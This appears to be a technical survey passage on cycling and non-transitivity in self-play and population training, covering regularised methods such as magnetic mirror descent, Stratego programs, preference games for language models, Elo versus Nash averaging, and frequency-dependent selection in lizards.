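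In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing drone races past copies of itself 75% of the time. Its other opponents come from a fixed league of 20 policies, four of which learned only to fly fast laps and ignore other drones. The league adds behaviour that self-play alone would miss, but unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, it can't adapt to new weaknesses in the drone's policy.

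A league can also teach an agent to exploit weak opponents. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against a league of strong players, scripted players with typical faults, and its own past versions. Some cycling is useful here because, as the agent moves between strategies, its past versions provide a range of flawed opponents.

Researchers have also applied the idea to language model safety. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes work that trains a defending model against a varied population of attacking models, so that the defender learns to resist more than one style of attack.

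Finished agents have often lost to new exploiters trained against them. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), league training made agents more robust than a model trained without opponents, but a new exploiter still won 94% of games against the league's best agent. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports similar results for competitive Pokémon agents trained by other methods, including fictitious play. After 3 million training steps, exploiters won nearly every game against each of the four strongest agents tested. One of those agents had won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong human players could also learn to beat it after enough consecutive games.

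## Regularised self-play without a population

Populations keep self-play from returning to old strategies, but each new agent must be stored and trained against. Regularised self-play needs only one agent and a reference strategy, often the one that plays every move with equal probability. Training penalises the agent for moving away from the reference, which turns the cycling into an inward spiral, much as a gradient penalty does in the Dirac-GAN. The penalty also moves the point where play settles, so that it no longer matches the game's equilibrium, and training must later weaken the penalty or move the reference to correct this.

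### Rock-paper-scissors with a penalty

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, study a method called magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference strategy is the "magnet". At each step, a player chooses the new mixture that maximises

expected payoff − α × KL(new, magnet) − (1/η) × KL(new, current)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two mixtures differ. The weight α sets the strength of the pull towards the magnet, and η is the step size. In a game with finitely many moves, the solution is

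p_new(a) is proportional to [p(a) × m(a)^(αη) × exp(η × payoff of a)]^(1/(1 + αη))

where p(a) and m(a) are the current mixture's and the magnet's probabilities of move a. With α = 0 this is the multiplicative weights rule, which drifts away from a fully mixed equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform magnet, m(a) is the same for every move and drops out. The penalty then acts only through the exponent 1/(1 + αη), which is below 1 and so makes the mixture slightly more even at each step. Close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²/3)/(1 + αη). With η = 0.1 and no penalty, the distance grows by about 0.17% per step. With α = 0.1 it shrinks by 0.83% per step and halves about every 84 steps, while play still circles the equilibrium about once every 109 steps. At the same α, the penalty is too weak to stop play from moving outwards once η exceeds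 about 0.62.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues prove that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the last iterate converges exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff. If the magnet is uniform, each player in this equilibrium chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(payoff/α), so better moves are more likely but every move keeps some probability.

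In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this point and the Nash equilibrium are both uniform, so they coincide. They differ in the earlier version with unequal stakes, where a win is worth 1 for scissors against paper and 0.1 for the other two pairings. The table shows where play settles with a uniform magnet.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 63.3% | 3.1% | 33.6% | 0.031 |
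| α = 0.01 | 83.0% | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.004 |
| Nash equilibrium | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 |

A weak penalty gives a better answer but takes far longer to reach it, because the pull is weaker and the steps have to be smaller. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the best step size is 3α. Halving the distance to equilibrium then takes about 47 steps with α = 0.1 and about 4,600 with α = 0.01. It therefore makes sense to start with a strong penalty and large steps, and to reduce both during training.

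### Regularised Nash dynamics

Another way to remove the bias is to keep the penalty and move the reference. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) developed the theory for games that unfold over several moves with hidden information. It shows that follow-the-regularised-leader learning is recurrent in such games too, and that several changes to the reward make it converge to a slightly shifted equilibrium. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training method for large networks, regularised Nash dynamics. It repeats three steps:

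1. Change the reward. A player who chooses move a with probability p(a), where the reference has probability m(a), loses α log(p(a)/m(a)). The opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. Let both players learn in this changed game until their strategies stop moving.
3. Make the resulting strategies the new reference, and return to the first step.

Within a round, the penalty makes the divergence between the fixed point and the players' current strategies keep falling until play reaches the fixed point. In rock-paper-scissors without the penalty, the corresponding quantity stays constant because it depends only on the product of the players' six action probabilities, which the replicator dynamics conserve.

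Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method on Matching Pennies, with α = 0.2 and a reference that almost always shows heads. The table gives their first fixed point, and solving the same equations again gives the next two.

| | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47.2% | 38.7% |
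| After round 3 | 47.7% | 50.1% |

Near the equilibrium, each round brings the pair about five times closer to it. A smaller α would increase the gain per round, but each round would take longer because the inward pull within a round is proportional to α.

Magnetic mirror descent and regularised Nash dynamics both pull play towards a reference, the first by penalising the update and the second by changing the reward. As the reference moves, the sequence of fixed points in regularised Nash dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with a moving reference or a weakening penalty. The most successful applications of magnetic mirror descent nevertheless depend on weakening the penalty.

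### DeepNash and Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are about 10^66 possible arrangements at the start, compared with about 1,000 pairs of cards in Texas hold'em. A player whose arrangements or bluffs are predictable is easy to beat, so good play has to be random.

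Perolat and colleagues trained their program, DeepNash, from scratch with regularised Nash dynamics, using no human games or search. Each round of training lasted a fixed number of steps, and training moved gradually from one reference to the next. The network gives every move some probability, so the researchers also had to remove very unlikely moves that were clear mistakes.

DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the online platform Gravon, which put it third in both the yearly and the all-time rankings. These games don't show how well it would do against a prepared opponent. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that many strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with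 a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

### Seven thousand training runs

Most researchers had assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play fails in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested that assumption against seven methods:

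- three generic policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that led to better results: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent
- regularised Nash dynamics
- neural fictitious self-play
- policy-space response oracles (PSRO)
- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which reduces regret separately at every decision and is the standard way to solve poker-like games without networks

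Earlier comparisons mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, or played agents against each other in larger games, where non-transitive results can mislead. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five much larger games, usually in under two minutes. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the combined result of dice they roll in secret. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which the opponent's moves are hidden. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

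The comparison covered 50 settings for each method and game, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. A second round trained the five best settings for each method and game again with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and together they took over 345,000 processor hours.

The three generic methods did best and performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was far behind in every game. Matches between the trained agents gave similar results.

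The next table shows the size of each game and how PSRO did in the tuning runs. An information state is everything a player knows at one decision. The maximum exploitability is 1, which means a best-responding opponent wins every game.

| Game | Information states | Exploitability that the best tenth of PSRO settings reached | Median PSRO setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | – | – |
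| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.80 | 0.99 |

For comparison, magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex when Rudolph and colleagues checked their implementation. They also trained each PSRO best response up to 20 times longer, in case short training had hurt PSRO's results. The results got worse, with the best tenth of settings between 0.88 and 0.97. Longer training leaves fewer rounds in a fixed budget, so this doesn't show how PSRO would do with more computation. In Dark Hex, a few PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds. The first player can win that game with a pure strategy, so PSRO doesn't need a large mixture there.

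Runs without neural networks help explain why the older methods fell behind. After 512 rounds with exact best responses, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29 in the three games other than Liar's Dice that need mixed strategies, while a version of counterfactual regret minimisation had reached about 0.001 or less. Fictitious play itself therefore converges slowly. Counterfactual regret minimisation works very well in its exact form, so ESCHER's failure must come from the neural version or its settings.

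### The entropy setting

PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, which acts much like a penalty for moving away from the uniform mixture. PPO also limits how far the policy can change in one update, so it has the same two components as magnetic mirror descent. The successful runs therefore used regularised self-play, unlike rock-paper-scissors agents that chase each other's latest move, and they don't show that self-play works without regularisation.

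Performance depended heavily on the weight of the bonus. On average, the generic methods did best with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Those low defaults make sense in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a large bonus makes it harder to find the single best action. But researchers who used PPO with default settings as a baseline for hidden-information games may have blamed the method for poor results that were due to the low weight.

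### How far the comparison reaches

Defenders of population methods can dispute these results on several grounds. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original forms of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of newer variants exist, and one of them, Global PSRO, did far better than standard PSRO on Goofspiel. The hyperparameter search also favoured the policy gradient methods, because it centred their entropy weight on 0.05, which earlier work on magnetic mirror descent had found to be a good value. All methods still seemed to be improving at 10 million steps, so their ranking might change in longer runs.

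The five games are also much smaller than StarCraft. An agent can reach most situations in 3 × 3 Hex by chance, but random play will almost never produce a working StarCraft strategy. AlphaStar dealt with that problem by using exploiters and human data, and a penalty towards random play doesn't solve it. Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not established their hypothesis for hidden-information games in general.

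Later work supports them in a different kind of game. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, extend magnetic mirror descent to continuous actions, such as the size of a bet. A single bell curve can't represent a player who should choose either −1 or 1, so their policy mixes several curves. In games with several moves, their method beat neural fictitious self-play, and matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. But PSRO came closer to equilibrium in one single-move game whose equilibrium mixes infinitely many actions. PSRO adds a component every round, while their policy has a fixed number. A population can therefore help by representing a wider range of strategies, whether or not it prevents cycling.

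Kubíček and colleagues replace the magnet with the latest fixed point, as in regularised Nash dynamics. They prove that in convex-concave games each exact fixed point is closer to the equilibrium than the previous one. The new point can still be more exploitable, however, so a rise in exploitability during such training does not prove that the training is cycling.

### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues used the same ideas to build Ataraxos, the first Stratego program to beat the best humans. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, and gradually reduces both. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a weaker penalty can keep the policy moving inward only if the updates are smaller. Weakening the penalty too slowly left the program weak. Weakening it too fast produced quick gains at first, but then the policy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became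 easy to exploit. In separate tests with three random seeds, removing either schedule clearly affected the program's strength.

Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move against many such guesses. It then makes one more magnetic mirror descent update, for the current decision only. Searching raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty that keeps the searched policy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search adapted too closely to quirks of the program's own play.

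In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, had time to prepare between games and earned a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship.

These are better tests of exploitability than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but a person has little time to find a weakness in 20 games. An adversary trained against Ataraxos over millions of games, like the adversaries that beat KataGo, would be a harder test.

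In Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, regularised self-play alone produced a policy at least as good as the best humans. Without the search, the trained network won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players, by 29 wins to 17, 36 to 12 and 26 to 21.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 chips for a week, plus 4 for four days |
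| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

The figures for the duration and cost of DeepNash's training come partly from the memory of one of its developers. DeepNash and Ataraxos never played each other, because DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works. Ataraxos also uses a different network, a much faster simulator and a rule that discards uninformative moves from training, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving comes from its form of regularisation.

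### Noise that doesn't fade

Even with a well-chosen penalty, policy-gradient methods have to estimate how good each move was. PPO compares the outcome of a sampled game with the predicted outcome, and later random moves add noise to that comparison. In most single-agent tasks the noise shrinks as the agent settles on one best action, but at a mixed equilibrium the noise persists because the players keep choosing moves at random.

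*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) uses Matching Pennies to show the noise that comes from sampling later moves. Suppose the first player chooses heads and the second, without seeing that choice, picks heads or tails with equal probability. Heads is worth 0 on average, but each sampled game gives +1 or −1, even if the agent's estimate of the average is perfect. The paper's method, VRPO, trains a network to estimate the value of every possible move, and averages over the possible later moves instead of using only the one that was sampled. During training, this network can see the hidden information.

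On Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games, VRPO had more than 15% lower exploitability than PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent and another PPO variant, and used about 5% more computation. It complements regularisation because it keeps a penalty towards random play. Less noise should also make it easier to weaken this penalty, since noise moves play further from the equilibrium when the penalty is weak.

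VRPO also beat PerfectDou, previously the best program for the Chinese card game dou dizhu, after about 40% as much training. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it finished slightly ahead of the strong program Slumbot over a million hands, but Fan and Farina don't consider the margin decisive.

### Preference games between language models

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually score each answer separately, which rules out cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead sets up a game in which two models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer. At equilibrium, no other model would win more than half the time against the equilibrium model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this formulation to slightly earlier work by Wang and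 colleagues.

A group can have cyclic preferences even if nobody in it does. Munos and colleagues consider three possible answers and three kinds of people. The first kind prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each kind is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. If the three kinds are equally common, the population prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, each with probability 2/3.

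If the first kind makes up 30% of people and the others 35% each, a model trained on scores always gives answer 1. If the first kind becomes slightly more common than the others, the model switches entirely to answer 2. The equilibrium changes only gradually as the shares change, and in the 30% case it gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and answer 3 with probability 30%.

Storing many past versions of a language model takes a lot of memory, so Munos and colleagues wanted a method whose last iterate converges. They add a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from the model as it was before this training. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, then repeats two steps:

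1. Blend the current policy π with the original one μ, giving each answer a probability proportional to π^(1−ητ) × μ^(ητ).
2. Starting from this blend, raise the probability of each answer according to how often people would prefer it to the blend's answers.

The main difference from magnetic mirror descent is that the model competes with the blend instead of its current self. With step sizes that shrink suitably, the last iterate's divergence from the penalised equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The proof treats every answer as a separate entry in a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

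Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Mixing a little of the original policy into the opponent helped. The best version gave the original policy a weight of 0.125 and won 59% of comparisons with ordinary self-play, while a model trained only against the original policy won 21%. The best version also won 60% of comparisons with a model trained on scores, though they caution that this comparison isn't fair because the two methods learned from different models of human preference.

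*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies extragradient to the same kind of penalised game, which combines two of the remedies for rotation.

### Whether preferences and language models cycle

The case for preference games relies more on the possibility of cycles than on measurements of how common they are. Munos and colleagues point to a long-running debate about whether individuals have non-transitive preferences, and argue from constructed examples. Their results contain a small cycle. The judge preferred the score-trained model to the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model to an averaged model 51.2%, and the averaged model to the score-trained one 51.0%. Margins this small could easily be due to chance, and the best Nash-MD version beat all three models by much more.

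Huang and colleagues combined ratings with disc games, which raised prediction accuracy only slightly. This indirectly suggests that ratings capture most of the information in their data. The extra flexibility of disc games may also improve accuracy for reasons other than cycles.

Their *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) also uses the split to guide self-play. Training starts with the ratings alone and gradually adds the cyclic part, so the model learns what makes answers better in general before it learns finer trade-offs. The trained model scored higher on two common tests of chat models than models trained by self-play with either a pure rating model or a pure cyclic one. These results support the combined method, but they don't show whether the schedule prevented cycling, because the tests measure answer quality.

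Some language-model self-play resembles GAN training more than a contest between answers. In a method called SPIN, a model repeatedly learns to favour human-written answers over those of its previous version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to a game between a policy and a reward trained to distinguish human answers from generated ones. Its guarantee concerns how close the policy and reward, averaged over all rounds, are to equilibrium. The algorithm returns the last policy, however, and the guarantee doesn't rule out that policy cycling as training continues.

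SPIN keeps each model close to its predecessor, which limits the size of each step but does not pull training towards a fixed point. Li and colleagues propose a version that also penalises large rewards, to keep the rewards bounded and training stable. The penalty also gives the reward player some curvature of its own, as R1 does for a GAN's discriminator.

It remains unclear whether language models cycle in this kind of training. Munos and colleagues warn that methods without regularisation may oscillate, but all their trained models, including the one from ordinary self-play, were trained with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, so their experiment can't show what would happen without one. A more direct test would be to save a model after every round and have a judge compare all the versions, as Hernandez and colleagues did with their rock-paper-scissors agents.

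## Whether training that cycles optimises anything, and how progress is measured

When a network trains on a single loss, a falling loss indicates progress. Letcher and colleagues point out that games between networks have no such measure, because the game vector field is generally not the gradient of any single function.

In the xy game, for example, the field (y, −x) is not the gradient of any function. If it were, the derivative of the first entry with respect to y would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x, because both would be the same second derivative, but they are 1 and −1. With infinitely small steps, play also returns to its starting point, so no function of the parameters can keep falling along the way, whether or not the updates follow its gradient.

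Even in a game without a single objective, training can reduce some quantity. In ½x² + xy − ½y², the distance from the equilibrium can shrink, and in rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of the players' average strategies can fall. But neither quantity is a loss that the players minimise, and computing the distance requires already knowing the equilibrium.

### What cycling rules out

The statement that training "optimises" can mean at least three things:

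- Each player changes its parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss.
- The players' joint training maximises or minimises some quantity.
- The trained network itself pursues a goal.

Cycling shows that players can each follow their own gradient without jointly optimising anything. In the xy game, both players' losses return to exactly their starting values after every full cycle.

Whether a trained network pursues a goal is a separate question from whether its training optimises anything. A self-play agent that has returned to an old strategy may try to win as consistently as one whose training converged. Letcher and colleagues analyse how parameters move during training, so their results don't show what goals, if any, the finished network has.

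### Losses that depend on the opponent

Letcher and colleagues also note that a GAN's losses measure image quality poorly. Each loss measures one network against the current version of the other. In the original GAN, the value V is −log 4 at equilibrium, but an untrained discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every image also gives −log 4, however bad the images are. Images can also get worse as the generator's loss falls, as happened in Farnia and Ozdaglar's test with a frozen discriminator.

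Researchers therefore judge GANs by outside measures such as the inception score. Letcher and colleagues think this score helps little during training and cannot replace looking at samples.

Self-play has the same problem, because an agent wins about half its games against its latest copy whether or not it is improving.

### Why Elo can't represent a cycle

Elo ratings are meant to give each agent a number that holds against any opponent. If agents i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted probability that i wins is

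1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

After each game, an agent's rating changes by the difference between the actual and predicted results, multiplied by a constant, often 16 or 32. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues show that the ratings settle when every agent's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. If all pairs play equally often, the ratings depend only on how many games each agent wins, not on which opponents it beats.

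Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of their games. Every agent wins half its games overall, so all three get the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts 50% for every match, although the favourite wins 90% of the time.

Balduzzi and colleagues extend Elo by giving each agent two more numbers, which act as its position in a disc game. The table compares Elo with this extension on the cycle of Go programs from earlier.

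| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value against Policy | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against Value | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while the extended version gives the right one in all three. But the extended version uses three numbers per agent, which don't put the agents in a single order, so its better predictions don't show which agent is best.

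Duplicate agents distort Elo as well. Suppose the favourites in the A, B, C cycle win 99% of the time, and someone enters a second copy of C. The copy gives B another opponent it nearly always beats and A another it nearly always loses to. B's Elo rating is then about 180 points above A's, which implies that B will win 74% of their games, although A actually wins 99% of them.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes Elo as still widely used, including for language models in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. These votes can form a cycle even if no single voter's preferences do, as in Munos and colleagues' example.

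A single ranking can also hide head-to-head results when language models play games. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models from early 2026 play each other at poker and ranked them by average winnings. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third because it won by large margins when it won. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These results don't have to form a cycle, but nobody could predict them from the ranking. For the team game Werewolf, *Game Arena* uses a game-theoretic rating instead of Elo, mainly because Elo doesn't separate a player's skill from the advantages of its role.

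### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a replacement for Elo. It works as follows:

1. Turn each win rate into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.
2. Treat the resulting table as a zero-sum game in which each player picks an agent, and find its Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads probability most evenly.
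3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

In the A, B, C cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a probability of 1/3, and all three score 0. Adding a second copy of C splits C's probability between the two copies and leaves every score at 0. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium gives it a probability of 1, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it.

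However, a small change in win rates can make the scores jump. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in about 82% of their games, while A and C are almost evenly matched. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and all score 0. If C wins 49.9%, A beats both others, and B's score drops to −1.5 because only its results against A now count. Telling these two cases apart would take far more than a few hundred games, so B's score could depend on luck.

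*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that Nash averaging weights wins by their size, so one expected win of 10 outweighs seven wins of 1. Maximal lotteries, a voting method that also solves a zero-sum game, use only the order of preference.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the agents in the table, and that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. They also applied it to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, weighting the games as well as the agents. The human baseline tied for first place. They suggest that programs had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suit programs.

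### Exploitability and the performance of populations

Exploitability measures an agent by its worst result, so it also works in cyclic games. In practice, as Garnelo and colleagues note, researchers can only test against a limited set of opponents, so an agent looks safer than it is if the set lacks a strategy that exploits its weaknesses.

Exploitability also doesn't reflect most of the progress in a game like Go. If the payoff is the win rate minus 0.5, a beginner whom some opponent can beat every time has exploitability 0.5. KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 even at a superhuman setting, so the two differ by at most 0.03.

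Relative population performance scores a population by its average payoff against another population when both play their best mixtures of agents. AlphaStar's developers used it to compare leagues. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding an agent to a population never lowers its score against another population. If payoffs depend only on the agents' ratings, the score compares only the best agent on each side.

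A population can improve on this measure even when no single agent becomes harder to exploit. Suppose plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors saves every agent, and we compare the saved population with one that contains all three moves. A population with only rock scores −1. Adding paper raises the score of its best mixture to −1/3, and adding scissors raises it to 0. The latest agent's exploitability is 1 throughout.

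But two populations can score 0 against each other and still differ greatly. In the disc game, three evenly spaced agents at a distance of 0.1 from the centre score 0 against three at a distance of 1, although the outer three can win ten times as much against an exploitable opponent. Similarly, if a game let players force a draw, a population that had learned only how to do that could never lose.

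Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measure effective diversity, the average size of the wins among agents in the equilibrium mixture, counting losses as zero. It is about 0.29 for the outer three and 0.003 for the inner three. Diversity doesn't measure strength either, because it is zero whenever one agent dominates the rest.

None of these measures can account for strategies that nobody has found.

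### Coevolving programs

Researchers met this problem in the 1990s when evolving populations of programs against each other. A program's fitness depended on its current opponents, so populations could cycle through the same strategies without lasting progress. In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", which keeps the best program from each generation and tests new programs against a sample of these. Training against saved copies of a neural network uses the same idea.

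### Natural selection without rising fitness

Biologists have been asking for longer whether such a process optimises anything. Selection is frequency-dependent when the fitness of a type, roughly its rate of reproduction, depends on how common that type is. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, credit Sewall Wright with first noticing that such selection can lower a population's average fitness.

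Their model has two types, A and B. For example, suppose B always has fitness 0.8 and A has fitness 1 − 0.5p, where p is A's share of the population. A is fitter than B as long as its share is below 40%, so selection raises it to that level. But average fitness peaks at 0.82 when A's share is 20%, then falls back to 0.80 as the share rises to 40%, because each additional A lowers the fitness of the other As.

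Nothing cycles in this example, which shows that a process can settle down without maximising the average. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* describes a real case in a virus that infects bacteria. A type that competes harder inside shared host cells can invade when rare, but once it has taken over, average fitness is lower than before.

When the types play rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, every win for one type is an equal loss for another. Average fitness therefore stays at zero while the types' shares cycle under the replicator dynamics.

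### The side-blotched lizard

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported the best-known biological example of non-transitivity in 1996, and *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) uses it to introduce the subject. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three throat colours. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue males defend smaller territories. Yellow males look like females, hold no territory and sneak matings on other males' land. Orange males take females from blue males, yellow males succeed among orange males, and blue males do well against yellow males.

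Each form could spread when rare, but another form could invade once it was common. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. These years cover only one cycle, and chance or weather could also have caused the changes.

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analysed lizard records from 1990 to 2013 and from three further populations in which researchers had altered the mix of colours. They confirmed the cycle of best responses, but found that each colour form does worst when it is common. Under constant conditions, the population would therefore spiral within a few years to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. Heat and population density shift this equilibrium from year to year, so the population keeps moving towards a new one. As in the game ½x² + xy − ½y², gradual change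 converges even though best responses cycle.

*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) weakens these estimates by showing that earlier studies, including Friedman and colleagues', used the wrong genetic model. Those studies assumed a separate gene variant for each colour, but Corl and colleagues found only two, one for orange males and one that blue and most yellow males share. Males with the shared variant probably turn yellow if they fail to win a territory.

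The game still holds after this correction. In simulations with 100 lizards, a gene variant was lost within 1,000 generations in 91% of runs of the old model, but in only 3% of runs of the new model when 40% of the males with the shared variant turned yellow.

### Whether selection still produces optimisers

Biologists who describe organisms as if they were maximising fitness can appeal to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem without claiming that average fitness rises. Svensson and Connallon explain the theorem by splitting the change in average fitness into two parts. The first is the genetic variation in fitness, which is never negative and measures how much selection would raise average fitness if conditions stayed the same. The second is the effect of changing conditions, including changes in how common each type is. In the example with types A and B, when A's share is 30%, selection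 adds about 0.0005 per unit of time and the change in conditions subtracts about 0.0016.

*Frequency dependence 3.0* describes a similar approach in the theory of evolutionarily stable strategies, which is based on how well a rare mutant would do in an environment set by the existing population. A strategy is stable if no such mutant can spread, much as no player gains by changing strategy alone at a Nash equilibrium. On this view, selection favours whatever does best given what the others do, so average fitness can fall.

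Svensson and Connallon cite several philosophers and population geneticists who reject the idea that selection maximises fitness. Frequency dependence gives critics a strong argument, because selection itself changes the conditions that Fisher's theorem holds constant, so the population may never climb towards the maximum that the theorem seems to imply. In a pure rock-paper-scissors game, no single form can resist every mutant, so the best form keeps changing. Svensson and Connallon accept that average fitness can fall, but still build their model around a fitness peak because they consider that approach useful in empirical work.
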